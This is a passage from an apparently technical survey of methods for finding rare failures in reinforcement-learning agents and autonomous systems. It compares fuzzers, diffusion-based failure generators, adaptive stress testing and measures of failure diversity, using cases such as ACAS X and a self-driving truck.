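This rule favours extreme values. In three of the tasks these are also the hardest, for example when a pole the agent must balance starts out leaning and moving. In the fourth, Mountain Car, the agent has to drive a weak car out of a valley by building up speed. The hardest start should be at the bottom with no speed, so Lin, Meng and Zheng shifted the preference to the middle of the range. PRT therefore relies on a person's judgement of which starts are difficult, and includes an even spread of tests in case that judgement is wrong.

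The table gives the average number of tests to the first failure over 20 repetitions. It also includes QD, an evolutionary search that looks for varied behaviour as well as low reward.

| Method | Cart Pole | Lunar Lander | Mountain Car | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRT | 63 | 70 | 444 | 525 |
| MDPFuzz | 2,341 | 616 | 96 | 1,268 |
| CureFuzz | 2,183 | 614 | 1,502 | 1,117 |
| QD | 1,617 | 567 | 656 | 1,789 |
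| Random testing | 492 | 533 | 2,177 | 1,261 |

In Cart Pole, the pole-balancing task, every successful run earns the same reward, which makes it the pass/fail version of the twenty-feature problem. All three searches did much worse than random testing, probably because failures were clustered, which made a slightly altered copy of a safe state less likely to fail than a random state.

In Lunar Lander, some safe states in the middle of the range earned low rewards and may have drawn the searches away from the failures. Mountain Car suited the searches much better because low-reward states surrounded the failures, and MDPFuzz needed only 96 tests. PRT did worse there because the failures were some distance from the point the researchers expected to be hardest.

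The figure of 96 tests understates the testing involved. Each of the two fuzzers started with 2,000 random states from which the agent had succeeded, and the table doesn't count the runs that checked them. At the agent's failure rate, a tester who does 2,000 random runs has about a 67% chance of seeing a failure before the fuzzer starts.

PRT's advantage on the humanoid is also smaller than it looks in the table. The agent failed in 112 of 100,000 random runs, so random testing should take about 890 tests on average to find a failure, and the 1,261 in the table is partly bad luck. PRT needs about 40% fewer tests than 890. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that several of the humanoid differences weren't statistically significant. All four agents failed more often than once in 2,000 runs, so the experiment gives little evidence about much rarer failures, for which a good guess about where to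 look would help far more.

### Local optima

A search can also get stuck when its score is accurate. Suppose the parking agent crashes only when it starts close to its spot in a crowded car park. If the search begins with the agent far from its spot in an empty car park, neither moving the agent closer nor adding cars raises the danger on its own. A hill climber that changes one parameter at a time will therefore stay where it is, at a *local optimum*, which is a state at least as dangerous as its neighbours but less dangerous than some state further away.

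*Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017) uses mazes with this kind of trap to test methods for evolving robot controllers. In its hard maze, a dead end looks promising, and the search has to pass through lower-scoring areas to reach the goal.

The simplest remedy for a stuck search is to restart it from another random state. If one random start in ten leads to a failure, 22 starts give a 90% chance of finding one. This is still a form of random testing, but the tester only has to draw a state from which the search can reach a failure, which may be far more likely than drawing a failing state. Genetic algorithms can also get unstuck by combining parts of two states, such as the starting position from one and the parked cars from the other.

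Restarts don't help if hardly any starts lead to the failure. In the extreme case, the twenty-feature system might return a score that rises with the number of features that are *no*. Any search that followed that score would end up at the state furthest from the failure.

### False peaks in the predictor

A predictor's mistakes harm an editing search more than they harm a filter, because the search moves towards falsely high scores from every direction.

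Indago's results on the humanoid suggest this is a serious problem. When the classifier predicted a failure in held-out training data, it was right 62% of the time. But even the best version of the search built 100 states, choosing each for its high predicted danger, and only 4 of them led to failures.

False peaks may explain only part of the difference. The held-out labels came from weaker versions of the agent, so some were probably out of date. A constructed state also had to fail in most of its ten runs to count. Even so, a tester can't treat the predictor's accuracy on ordinary data as a search's success rate. The only reliable way to check constructed states is to run the system from them.

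### Finding the same failure again

Starting from old failures also makes it harder to tell how much the editing contributes. In parking, Biagiola and Tonella found 31 failures by replaying failures from training and only 27 with their best search, so much of the search's success may come from its starting points. On the humanoid, replay found only 1 failure, so the 3 or 4 that the best searches found were probably due to the editing.

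Searches also return to failures they have already found. Once QD found a failing state, it concentrated on altering that state, and in Cart Pole it missed a separate group of failures. Indago's genetic algorithm found 42 driving failures and the hill climber found 11, but most of the 42 followed similar paths. Copies of a few successful states can take over the genetic algorithm's population, whereas each hill climb starts afresh. Biagiola and Tonella prefer the hill climber for this reason.

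In *The Pursuit of Diversity*, Bartlett, Liem and Panichella (2025) extended Indago to search directly for varied states. Their tool, INDAGO-Nexus, keeps an archive of the states it has already chosen and scores each new state on its predicted danger and its distance from the archive. One state beats another only if it is at least as good on both scores and better on at least one. This usually leaves a group of unbeaten states, some more dangerous and others farther from the archive. When the group stops improving, the tool adds one of its states to the archive and starts again with a new population.

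Choosing the most dangerous state in the group largely defeats the purpose. In parking, it led to 3 or 4 kinds of failure, compared with about 7 when the tool chose a compromise between danger and novelty. (Bartlett, Liem and Panichella counted kinds by grouping failed runs according to the car's path.)

They compared the compromise version with Indago's genetic algorithm over 50 repetitions. In parking, the compromise version found fewer failures (a median of 10, compared with 14.5) but more kinds of failure (7, compared with 5). In driving, it found 5.5 kinds, compared with 3, although results varied a great deal between repetitions. On the humanoid, both tools typically found a single kind, since a search that finds only one or two failures has little room for variety.

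Bartlett and colleagues also report that INDAGO-Nexus reached its first failure 18% to 67% sooner than the older tool. However, the older tool's times were almost identical in every repetition, which seems to reflect a fixed time limit more than how hard the failures were to find. The gain in variety is more convincing evidence, and a developer who wants to repair the agent would probably find seven kinds of failure more useful than a few extra examples of the same five kinds.

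## How can a model learn to generate failing scenarios?

A search that edits states has to start again for every failure it builds. Training a *generator* takes many more runs, but the generator can then produce many failing cases. It can also represent several kinds of failure at once, whereas a search tends to keep finding the same kind.

### What a diffusion model does

Several recent generators are *diffusion models*, the kind of neural network used in many image generators. A diffusion model learns to turn random noise into new examples that resemble its training data.

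Suppose the training data are sequences of pushes that toppled the humanoid. The tester first spoils each sequence by adding noise in K small steps:

x_k = √(1 − β_k) · x_(k−1) + √β_k · noise

Here x_0 is the original sequence and β_k sets how much noise is added at step k. After the last step, the sequence looks like pure noise. The network learns to reverse one step at a time by estimating x_(k−1) from x_k. To produce a new sequence, the tester starts from fresh noise and applies the network K times.

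Different starting noise leads to different sequences of pushes, so one network can produce both forward and backward falls. A single bell curve, the simplest proposal distribution in the cross-entropy method, either covers only one kind of fall or also includes the harmless pushes in between.

The tester can also attach a label to each training example and later ask for new examples with a chosen label. This makes the model *conditional*. For failure testing, the useful label is the run's robustness score.

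### Training on near misses

In *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024) present DiFS, a method that trains a conditional diffusion model to produce *disturbances*, such as sensor errors or unwanted torques during a run. The model's target is the distribution of disturbances among failing runs, which is also the zero-variance target in importance sampling. A model that matched this distribution exactly would produce each kind of failure in its true proportion.

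DiFS starts without any recorded failures and works towards them in rounds:

1. Draw 10,000 disturbance sequences from their ordinary distribution, run the system with each, and record the robustness scores.
2. Set a threshold that separates the worst half of the runs from the rest, and train the model on all the sequences, labelled with their scores.
3. Ask the model for 10,000 new sequences, spreading the requested scores evenly between the threshold and outright failure. Run the system with each.
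4. Add the new runs to the record, and retrain the model on every recorded sequence that scored below the threshold.
5. Tighten the threshold to the worst half of the new batch, and repeat from step 3 until the threshold reaches failure.

The model often misses the requested score, especially in early rounds. These misses don't harm the record, because each sequence is stored with its actual score.

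Asking for scores beyond the threshold makes the method much faster. In the simplest test, a state is a pair of numbers drawn from a standard bell curve, and it fails if the first is more than 3 from zero and the second is above 3. About 3.6 draws in a million fail. (Delecki and colleagues report a rate ten times higher, which doesn't fit their definition.) Halving the probability each round would take 18 rounds to reach that rate, but DiFS took about four, and a version without labels took eight.

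### How well DiFS worked

The other four systems were simulated machines. A controller had to keep a pendulum within 30 degrees of upright, drive a car through an intersection, set a lunar lander down on its pad, or pull an F-16 out of a dive. The generator controlled the torque on the pendulum and the sensor errors in the other three.

| System | Numbers in one sequence | Failure probability | Runs allowed for training | Failures expected in as many random runs |
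|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-number test | 2 | 3.6 in a million | 50,000 | 0.2 |
| Pendulum | 100 | 1 in 4,800 | 50,000 | 10 |
| Intersection | 96 | 1 in 5,000 | 100,000 | 20 |
| Lunar lander | 400 | 1 in 1.8 million | 100,000 | 0.06 |
| F-16 | 1,200 | 1 in 9,100 | 100,000 | 11 |

After training, more than 66% of the generated sequences made the lander or the F-16 fail. For the two-number test, the figure was about 90%.

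Delecki and colleagues also measured *coverage*, the share of real failures that had a generated failure among their close neighbours, using 1,000 real failures collected by random testing. DiFS covered 84% of them in the two-number test. With the same number of runs, the cross-entropy method covered less than half of the failures in the two-number test, the pendulum and the lander, all of which can fail in more than one direction. DiFS had higher coverage than the cross-entropy method on all five systems.

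The lander is the clearest case for a generator. Random testing took 2 billion runs and 520 days of computing to collect about 1,100 failures. At the same simulation speed, DiFS could train and produce 1,000 failures in about 40 minutes of simulation, plus a similar time to train the network. But a generator would not have helped a tester who wanted only one F-16 crash, because the same number of runs used for training would have produced about 11 crashes if drawn at random. Even if an editing search needed 500 runs per failure, a generator trained on 100,000 runs would use fewer runs only when the tester wanted more than about 200 failures.

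Coverage is a useful measure, but it requires a large sample of real failures, which testers don't have for the systems that most need a generator. It also barely drops when a generator misses a rare failure mode. If one failure in 500 came from a separate mode, a generator could miss it and still have 99.8% coverage.

DiFS also trains on its own output, so a kind of failure that disappears in an early round may never return. This should be less likely than in the cross-entropy method, because DiFS keeps the data from every round, while the cross-entropy method discards earlier batches.

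### One generator for many starting situations

DiFS holds the initial state fixed. For example, every F-16 run starts at 600 feet with the nose 30 degrees down. Wang, Schlichting and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems*, removed this restriction for a car at a four-way intersection. Their model also takes the starting positions and speeds of the car and one other vehicle as input, and produces sensor errors that could make the two collide. They trained a separate model for each road the other vehicle could arrive from, using the worst 10% of runs in each round.

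| Other vehicle arrives from | Random runs that crash | Generated runs that crash | Cross-entropy runs that crash | Coverage, diffusion model | Coverage, cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South | 0.00015% | 21.3% | 0% | 80% | none |
| West | 0.0022% | 0.94% | 0.69% | 43% | 24% |
| East | 0.0093% | 1.6% | 1.4% | 78% | 38% |
| North | 0.076% | 0.48% | 1.3% | 90% | 48% |

The southern scenario had the rarest crashes and by far the largest gain, around 150,000-fold. Wang and colleagues think the cross-entropy method failed there because the crashes were too widely scattered for a bell curve to represent. In the northern scenario, 90 hours of training raised the crash rate only about sixfold, and the cross-entropy method did better in about 32 hours.

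Wang and colleagues attribute the lower crash rates partly to coverage, since a generator that produces varied failures will include some that cause crashes less reliably. Chance may also lower the rates. The generator doesn't control the other vehicle's driving style or the test car's destination, which vary at random, so even the best sequence of sensor errors may cause a crash only some of the time. Running each generated sequence several times would show how much this randomness matters.

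### Generating the execution as well

A generator that produces only inputs can't raise the failure rate above that of the most dangerous input. If that input leads to failure one time in 100, at most one run in 100 will fail.

In *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DIFFTILT)*, Khandait, Biswas and colleagues (2026) proposed getting round this limit by generating the input and the system's behaviour together. They train a diffusion model on random pairs, each made up of an input signal, such as a car's throttle and brake over 50 seconds, and the resulting behaviour. During the test, a second network learns to score pairs by how close they come to failure. The tester generates new pairs, using the second network's gradient to push each denoising step towards higher scores. The tester then runs the real system on one promising input and retrains the second network on the result.

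This is exponential tilting applied to pairs. It multiplies the probability of each pair by e^(βS), where S is the score and β sets the strength of the push. If every failing pair scores at least m higher than every safe one, the share of generated pairs that fail is at least

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p) · e^(−βm))

For p = 1 in 100,000, the share reaches one half when βm is 11.5. For p = 1 in a billion, βm has to be only 20.7, while a filter has to score 10,000 times as many states. No real score separates failures so cleanly. Khandait and colleagues prove that a score that tends to rank failures higher still helps, but they also warn that a stronger push magnifies the diffusion model's own errors.

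This way around the limit works inside the model but may not work in a test, because the real system receives only the input and produces its own execution. If chance decides whether a dangerous input leads to failure, every generated pair of input and predicted execution can show a failure even though only one in 100 real runs fails. Khandait and colleagues leave random systems to future work. For deterministic systems, where this problem doesn't arise, they prove that generating pairs is equivalent to choosing inputs. The practical benefit of generating pairs is that the predicted execution provides a gradient, which a black-box simulator doesn't.

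The experiments compared DiffTilt with FReaK, an existing search tool that approximates the system with a simpler linear model. In each trial, DiffTilt could use 34 to 46 runs on the first two systems, and both tools could use 216 on the third.

- For an automatic transmission with ten safety requirements, FReaK found a violation of every requirement in all ten trials, in one to nine runs on average. DiffTilt never found a violation of three of them.
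- For a line of five cars with six requirements, FReaK again succeeded every time. DiffTilt was much faster on the most complicated requirements, needing 10 to 18 runs for one that took FReaK 110, but on another it succeeded in only three trials out of ten.
- For a tractor with a trailer, DiffTilt succeeded in all ten trials of all six scenarios. FReaK succeeded in one to three trials in three scenarios, eight in another, and all ten in the remaining two.

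In the tractor test, where the results look strongest, "failure" means reaching a parking goal, so it is a planning problem. DiffTilt was also guided by a more informative score than FReaK could use. The counts leave out the 4,000 random pairs used to train the diffusion model. With only 500 pairs, DiffTilt failed every trial in two of the six scenarios.

These experiments provide little evidence about rare failures. With 4,000 training pairs and 16 unguided runs at the start of each trial, DiffTilt found a violation in fewer than 16 runs on average for five of the sixteen transmission and car requirements, so it must have found at least some of those violations before the guided search began.

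### An adversary that acts during the run

DiFS writes out a whole sequence of disturbances before the run starts. In *adaptive stress testing*, an adversary chooses them one at a time, and can base each choice on what has happened so far. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, train the adversary by reinforcement learning, with a reward in three parts:

- At each step, it receives log p(x | s), where p(x | s) is how likely the chosen disturbance x is in the current situation s.
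- If the run ends in failure, it receives a fixed bonus, R_E.
- If the run ends safely, it loses d, the distance by which the system missed failing.

The logarithms add up over the run, and a sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a product. Maximising the total therefore leads to the most likely sequence of disturbances that causes a failure.

Suppose an adversary can push the humanoid once per step, and pushes follow a standard normal distribution. The adversary's reward for a push of size a is its log-likelihood, which is −a²/2 if we leave out a constant. One push of 4 gives a reward of −8, while two pushes of 2.5 give a total of −6.25. If either option topples the humanoid, the adversary should choose the two smaller pushes, which are nearly six times as likely.

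The bonus, R_E, has to be large enough that the adversary scores higher by causing a failure than by not causing one. If R_E were zero and the humanoid normally missed falling by 0.3 metres, the adversary would do better to leave it alone and lose 0.3 points than to push it over and lose 6.25. But if the adversary had no preference for likely disturbances, failures would often be too easy to find. As Lee and colleagues point out, an oncoming car can nearly always cause a crash by swerving at the last moment.

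They tested prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of a possible collision and tells them to climb or descend. They counted a failure when two aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. They drew 100 starting situations from a model based on US radar data, and the adversary controlled how the pilots flew when they weren't following an instruction. With 2,000 simulated flights per situation, the adversary found failures in 18 of the 100. Random testing found none in the same computing time.

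With three aircraft, the adversary found failures in 25 of 100 situations. In some of them, all three aircraft received the same instruction to climb, so they drew closer without gaining vertical separation. The developers already knew this could happen.

Lee and colleagues also searched for cases where ACAS X failed and the older system, TCAS, didn't. They found such cases in 10 of 2,700 starting situations, and the reverse in 22. This kind of comparison could help a developer check whether an update has introduced new failures.

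The ACAS X experiments used a tree search, which can't be reused because it starts afresh in each situation. The search needed 200,000 simulated flights to find failures in those 18 situations, or about 11,000 for each. In *Automatic Testing With Reusable Adversarial Agents*, Qin, Aréchiga and colleagues (2019) instead train an adversary that can be reused. Their example is a ghost chasing Pac-Man on a grid. A fixed sequence of moves, such as "three up, two left", may trap Pac-Man from one starting position and miss him from another, while a ghost that has learned to chase can adapt. Qin and colleagues set out conditions under which such an adversary still causes failures from new starting positions, or after developers have changed the system. They also limit what the adversary may do so that, for example, a car in front can't suddenly drive backwards.

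### Initial state or later events

These methods differ in which part of a run they control.

| Method | What it chooses | Where the initial state comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered random search | The initial state | Random draws, filtered by a predictor |
| Indago | The initial state | Edits to a random state or an old failure |
| DiFS | All disturbances, before the run | Fixed by the tester |
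| Wang and colleagues | All sensor errors, before the run | Random draws, given to the generator |
| DiffTilt | The input signal for the whole run | Not part of the search |
| Adaptive stress testing | Each disturbance, during the run | A random draw, then fixed |

Choosing the initial state is enough to find concentrated failures, but not diffuse ones, which depend mainly on what happens later. If the humanoid falls only after a rare burst of motor noise, even a perfect generator of poses won't help much. A generator of motor noise might make the humanoid fall in nearly every run, but only in a simulator.

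Conversely, some starting positions may be so safe that no disturbance can cause a failure. When the adversary found no failure in 82 of the 100 aircraft encounters, Lee and colleagues couldn't tell whether the search had missed one or none was possible. A tester who suspects that both the initial state and the disturbances matter can search over them together, but the search space is larger.

A tester could use DiFS for initial states alone. For the humanoid, the tester would draw 10,000 poses, record how close each run came to a fall, and train the model to generate poses instead of pushes. The two-number test already involves only an initial state, since nothing happens after the draw.

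In *Generative model-based testing on decision-making policies* (2023), Li, Wu and colleagues used a diffusion model to generate test cases for trained agents in driving, aircraft collision avoidance and games. They steered it towards runs that ended in unfamiliar states. It found more varied failures than earlier tools, and retraining the agents on those failures made them more robust than a baseline repair method did. *Exploring Critical Testing Scenarios for Decision-Making Policies* (2024) has a similar aim but uses a language model that receives feedback from earlier tests to generate the scenarios.

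*Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process* (2025) objects to a novelty measure based on final states because an agent typically interacts with its surroundings hundreds of times in a run, and looking only at the end can hide important differences. For example, two humanoids may end up in the same position on the floor, one after tripping over its own feet and the other after leaning too far back.

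Generated initial states must also be ones the system could reasonably handle. *MDPFuzz* (2021), which edits initial states instead of generating them, restricts its changes so that a better agent could have avoided every failure it finds. A trained generator needs a similar check, because a new state can resemble valid states and still be invalid.

### Starting without any failures

A generator needs examples to learn from, but a very reliable system rarely fails. The first batch of 10,000 lander runs had about a 0.6% chance of including a failure. DiFS could still start learning because some landings came closer to the edge of the pad than others. As its threshold moves, the target shifts from fairly ordinary landings to poor ones, and finally to actual misses.

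Testers can also make failures more common at first. Wang and colleagues set the sensor noise high enough to give a reasonable crash rate. A tester could start with high noise and reduce it as the generator improves.

Weaker versions of the system could also supply failures to train on, as they did for the 2018 predictor. The poses they failed from were, on the whole, more likely than random poses to make the finished humanoid fail, so a generator trained on them would have somewhat more to learn from. It would still need retraining on the finished controller.

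All these starting points depend on some runs being visibly closer to failure than others. If every safe run gets the same score, DiFS cannot select a worst half. Its threshold stays fixed, the model learns to imitate ordinary disturbances, and the search is no better than random testing. If the failure probability is 1 in a billion, all 100,000 runs would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of including a failure.

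DiffTilt ran into this problem with the transmission. Two of the three requirements it never violated concerned how long the car stayed in a gear. Gears change in whole steps, so many different throttle and brake signals had the same score, and the gradient gave no useful direction.

Adaptive stress testing could do even worse than random testing in this situation. Lee and colleagues suggest replacing the miss distance with a large constant penalty if no distance is available. Until the adversary happens to cause a failure, its reward then varies only with how likely the disturbances are, so it learns to prefer the most likely ones, which are usually the least dangerous.

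People can sometimes supply the missing score. Du and Driggs-Campbell (2023), in *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts*, asked people to label moments in simulated motorway driving as dangerous or safe. They trained a network on the labels and rewarded an adversary for creating moments that the network rated as dangerous. When the network's rating was uncertain, the reward relied more on the distance to the car in front. In one of two starting situations, the car broke a standard set of safety rules in a median of 32% of moments, compared with 21% when the reward was based on distance alone.

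This works for motorway driving because people can recognise danger before a crash. It wouldn't help with a system that behaves normally until one exact combination of conditions makes it fail, because runs that narrowly miss that combination look as safe as any others.

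## Are constructed failures possible, likely and distinct?

A search or a trained generator can produce hundreds of failures in a system that passes every random test. A developer may still be right to ignore them if no system could have avoided them or if they depend on conditions that will never occur. They may also all be instances of the same failure.

Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, ran into all of these problems when they tested a commercial self-driving truck's planner, the software that chooses the truck's path.

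### A truck that random testing couldn't crash

In the simulated test, a car cuts in front of the truck on a motorway. At every step, the tester adds an error to the truck's estimate of the car's position, and the run fails if the two collide. With random errors, the truck had no collisions in 2,000 runs, so we can be 95% confident that its collision rate is below about 1 in 670. A simple driver model, of the kind most academic studies test, crashed in 40.1% of runs.

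Warner and colleagues then tried adaptive stress testing, in which an adversary picks each error during the run, and DiFS, in which a diffusion model generates all the errors before the run starts.

| | Random testing | Adaptive stress testing | DiFS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | none | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Training time | none | 8.9 hours | 13.0 hours |
| Evaluation runs | 2,000 | 300 | 300 |
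| Evaluation time | 26.2 hours | 5.5 hours | 3.9 hours |
| Evaluation runs that ended in a collision | 0% | 94.6% | 3.1% |
| Computing cost per evaluation collision | no collisions | $0.023 | $0.518 |
| Average log-probability of the errors | no collisions | −2,870 | −1,491 |

The costs in the table leave out training. With training included, finding a collision cost about 6 cents with adaptive stress testing and $2.24 with DiFS, while random testing cost about $31 and found none. The table also leaves out the 4,500 runs that Warner and colleagues used beforehand to try 15 combinations of settings for adaptive stress testing, at 300 runs each.

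DiFS might have done better with more training. It did far better on the lunar lander and the F-16, where it had 100,000 training runs, a hundred times as many as here.

### Could a better system have avoided the crash?

Warner and colleagues calculated how hard the truck would have had to brake to avoid each of the nine DiFS collisions. In four of them, it would have had to decelerate at more than 7 m/s², which its brakes cannot do. They classed those four as unavoidable and the other five as planner failures.

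This test may be too lenient on the planner, because any truck that brakes too late reaches a point where it can no longer stop. On average, the first warning sign, a projected collision within 1.5 seconds, came 2.24 seconds before impact, and the truck passed its braking limit only 0.23 seconds before impact. A better planner might have braked sooner and avoided some of the four collisions.

Other adversaries create tasks that are impossible from the start, because their reward for causing failures doesn't depend on whether the task can be solved. *COvolve* (2026) describes the *minimax adversary*, which picks whichever environment makes the agent perform worst. For example, if it can place the walls of a maze, it will wall off the goal.

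One remedy is to write rules for what the adversary may do. Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues (2026), in *Dynasto*, based theirs on ISO 34502, a standard for testing automated vehicles on motorways. A crash counts as valid only if the other car left enough room when it began its manoeuvre. When both cars are in the same lane, the safe gap in metres is

(v² − u²)/10 + 0.2v + 5

where v is the speed of the car behind and u the speed of the car in front, in metres per second. If the tested car is doing 25 and another car cuts in at 20, the gap has to be at least 32.5 metres. A crash is also invalid if the other car brakes from inside the safe gap or accelerates into the tested car from behind.

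These rules change what an adversary learns. In the experiments by Humeniuk and colleagues, an adversary that earned the same reward for every collision found fewer valid failures than a genetic algorithm whose moves were fixed in advance. An adversary that earned a bonus for valid collisions found more than either. Replaying its moves from different starting positions and speeds produced 60% to 70% more valid failures within the same total budget.

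But the rules check the adversary's behaviour, and a crash may still be unavoidable when the adversary follows them. The formula assumes that both cars can brake equally hard and that the tested car reacts within 0.2 seconds. The rules can also exclude crashes that matter, since human drivers do cut in too closely and a self-driving car has to cope with them.

A more direct check is to show that something can succeed at the task. For a maze, a path-finding program is enough. For a humanoid pose, the tester could resume training from that pose and see whether the controller learns to stay up. If it does, the pose was manageable. Otherwise, the pose may be impossible or the training may have failed.

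The tested agent can sometimes prove that a task is possible by succeeding at it in some runs. In *From Failures to Learnable Worlds*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) generated simulated houses in which an agent had to find an object. They first discarded houses with no route to the object, then ran the agent five times in each of the rest and kept those where it succeeded two or three times. This left 668 of the 4,215 houses.

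Further training on the 668 houses raised the agent's success rate from 82.1% to 85.4%, compared with 84.4% for training on all 4,215. The one-point difference could easily be chance, since the test had only 1,550 episodes, but training on a sixth of the houses worked at least as well as training on all of them.

This filter suits training better than safety testing. An agent learns little from tasks it never solves, so leaving them out of training makes sense. But a safety tester is looking for poses from which the humanoid falls every time, and the filter would discard those along with the impossible ones.

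*Regret* can distinguish the two. It is the best achievable score on a task minus the score of the system under test.

| Maze | Best possible score | System's score | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal walled off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Solvable, but the system always fails | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Easy | 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

An adversary that maximises regret does best with a maze that someone can solve but the system can't, so it gains nothing from walling off the goal.

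Regret is hard to measure because the best possible score is usually unknown. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) reviews several substitutes for that score. One method, PAIRED, trains a second agent and measures how far it outperforms the first. If both fail, the estimated regret is zero, even if a third agent could have succeeded. Mead and colleagues instead estimate regret from the agent's own predictions of its score. These predictions can be too optimistic about impossible mazes, so any maze the agent has never solved gets a regret estimate of zero, which again discards the worst failures.

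For a finished product, the obvious stand-in is a competing product or an older version, as in Lee and colleagues' comparison of aircraft collision-avoidance systems. A tester could put a more cautious planner in the truck and repeat the errors that caused each crash. The score would have to reward progress as well as safety, because otherwise a planner could get a perfect score by keeping the truck parked.

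### Would the failure ever happen?

Filtered random search largely avoids this question because it uses only random draws, but something else must keep an adversary or a generator close to ordinary conditions. Adaptive stress testing penalises unlikely errors, and DiFS trains on errors that began as random draws.

The adversary's errors were still far less likely than those from DiFS. Their average log-probabilities differed by about 1,380, which is a factor of about 10^599 in density. That figure is only a rough guide, because each log-probability is summed over the whole run until the crash, so a longer run can have a lower total even if its errors are ordinary. But Warner and colleagues also found that the DiFS errors were about as likely as random ones.

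The adversary used unlikely errors because its reward fell by at least 5,000 whenever the truck got through safely, so causing a crash could increase its reward even when the errors were very improbable. In the trials of different settings, reducing this penalty from 10,000 to 500 raised the average log-probability from −5,360 to −2,465 but lowered the share of runs with a collision from 96% to 45%.

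An unlikely example doesn't prove that the failure mode is unlikely. To cause a crash, the errors had to shift the car's apparent position to the left. The adversary often shifted it to the right first, which made the sequence less likely and didn't contribute to the crash. A more likely sequence could therefore have caused the same collision.

The 94.6% mostly measures how good the adversary is. Across the trial settings, the share of runs with a collision ranged from 3% to 100%, although only the adversary's training changed. To turn such a count into a failure rate, the tester needs importance weights. If the nine DiFS collisions each had a weight of one in a million, the estimated rate would be 9/300 × 1/1,000,000, or 3 in 100 million. Despite their paper's title, Warner and colleagues used their methods only to find collisions, not to estimate a rate.

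Any such estimate would also depend on the assumed sensor errors. Warner and colleagues modelled these with a bell curve rather than measuring a real sensor. The curve's spread along the road is 1 metre plus 2% of the distance to the car, so a typical error at 50 metres is about 2 metres. They treat this as an upper bound that the truck's sensors must meet, and argue that a sensor with smaller errors should be at least as safe.

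This is a sensible way to write a specification, but it limits only the size of the errors. Adding up the log-probabilities treats each error as independent of the one before, although real errors can persist. Suppose a sensor places the car one standard deviation too far to the left for 100 steps in a row. If the errors were independent, the chance of an average error that large would be about 1 in 10^23, but a badly aligned sensor would produce it on every trip. The model may therefore overestimate the danger from random jitter and greatly underestimate the danger from a persistent error.

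### Is it one failure or many?

Warner and colleagues found three clusters when they grouped 300 failures from adaptive stress testing by their main patterns of error, although they say the method tends to find a single pattern of failure. The sideways errors were nearly the same in all three clusters, while the errors along the road varied much more. The team then reconstructed a typical sequence of errors for each cluster, and these sequences caused collisions in every scenario they tried.

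Researchers usually measure variety by sorting all the failures into k clusters of similar cases and calculating two numbers for each method:

- *Cluster coverage* is the share of the k clusters in which the method found at least one failure. (This is not the coverage measure used for DiFS in the last section.)
- *Entropy* measures how evenly the method's failures are spread. If s_i is the share of them in cluster i, it equals −(sum of s_i · log₂ s_i) / log₂ k, which runs from 0 to 1.

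Suppose a method finds 1,000 failures and there are four clusters.

| Failures in each cluster | Coverage | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 997, 1, 1, 1 | 100% | 2% |
| 500, 500, 0, 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 250, 250, 250, 250 | 100% | 100% |

The method in the top row has perfect coverage, but nearly all its failures are the same. In *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding* (2026), guided search and random testing both reached maximum coverage on some systems, so only entropy could distinguish them.

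Both measures depend on the number of clusters. The method in the middle row reaches two clusters. If a finer grouping split each of them in half, the method would reach four clusters out of six. Its coverage would rise to 67% and its entropy to 77%, although it would have found nothing new.

Testers usually use a formula to choose k. A common one is the silhouette score, which is high when each failure is much closer to its own cluster than to the nearest other cluster. Bartlett and colleagues increase k only if this score improves by at least 20%, to avoid counting noise as new kinds of failure. The number of clusters also depends on the algorithm. In *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026), one algorithm divided a set of results into three clusters and another put them all in a single cluster. The results had a standard deviation of only 5 centimetres,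 almost negligible for that system.

Comparisons between methods can be more reliable than the counts themselves. In *One Fuzzer, Many Reasoners* (2026), a stricter definition of "similar" raised the leading method's count from 11,659 clusters to 12,638. The other methods' counts also rose, and the top two stayed far ahead of the other five.

Coverage also counts only the kinds of failure that someone has already found. *DeepTest Tool Competition 2026* (2026) pooled the failures from all the competing tools before clustering them. This is fair to the competitors, but a tool can have 100% coverage and still miss the most dangerous failure in the system if no other tool found that kind of failure either.

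Even the formula for entropy varies between papers. In a test of emergency braking for pedestrians, *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) reports that a search guided by a failure predictor covered 11% of the clusters with an entropy of 91%. The formula above can't produce that combination for any realistic number of clusters, so the paper probably measures evenness only across the clusters that the search reached. The paper's own method was clearly the more varied of the two, covering 94% of the clusters, although its entropy was only 43%.

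What the tester compares matters at least as much as the formula. Two crashes can begin from very different positions and then unfold in the same way, so Humeniuk and colleagues described each crash as a sequence of events, such as "the other car cuts in, brakes, collision", and counted how many events they had to change to turn one sequence into another. Grouping similar sequences reduced about 200 distinct failures per system to about 12 patterns. They had tuned the grouping to match about 100 crashes they had already sorted into seven types, so the figure of 12 partly reflects their own judgement.

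Crashes that look alike can also have different causes. *SPHINX* (Do, Cao and colleagues, 2026) points out that one car may crash because it recognised a hazard too late and another because it was attending to an irrelevant part of the road. These failures need different repairs, but grouping crashes by the cars' movements could easily put them together.

Indago's successor showed a trade-off in parking between finding more failures and finding more kinds of failure. The same trade-off appears with language models. In *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* (2026), the search that found the most failures found less varied ones than versions of the same search that also rewarded novelty.

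### Does the failure exist outside the simulator?

Warner and colleagues didn't check whether their collisions would happen to a real truck. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways a simulator can mislead a tester. A false alarm is a failure that occurs only in the simulator. False confidence comes from real-world failures that the simulator can't reproduce.

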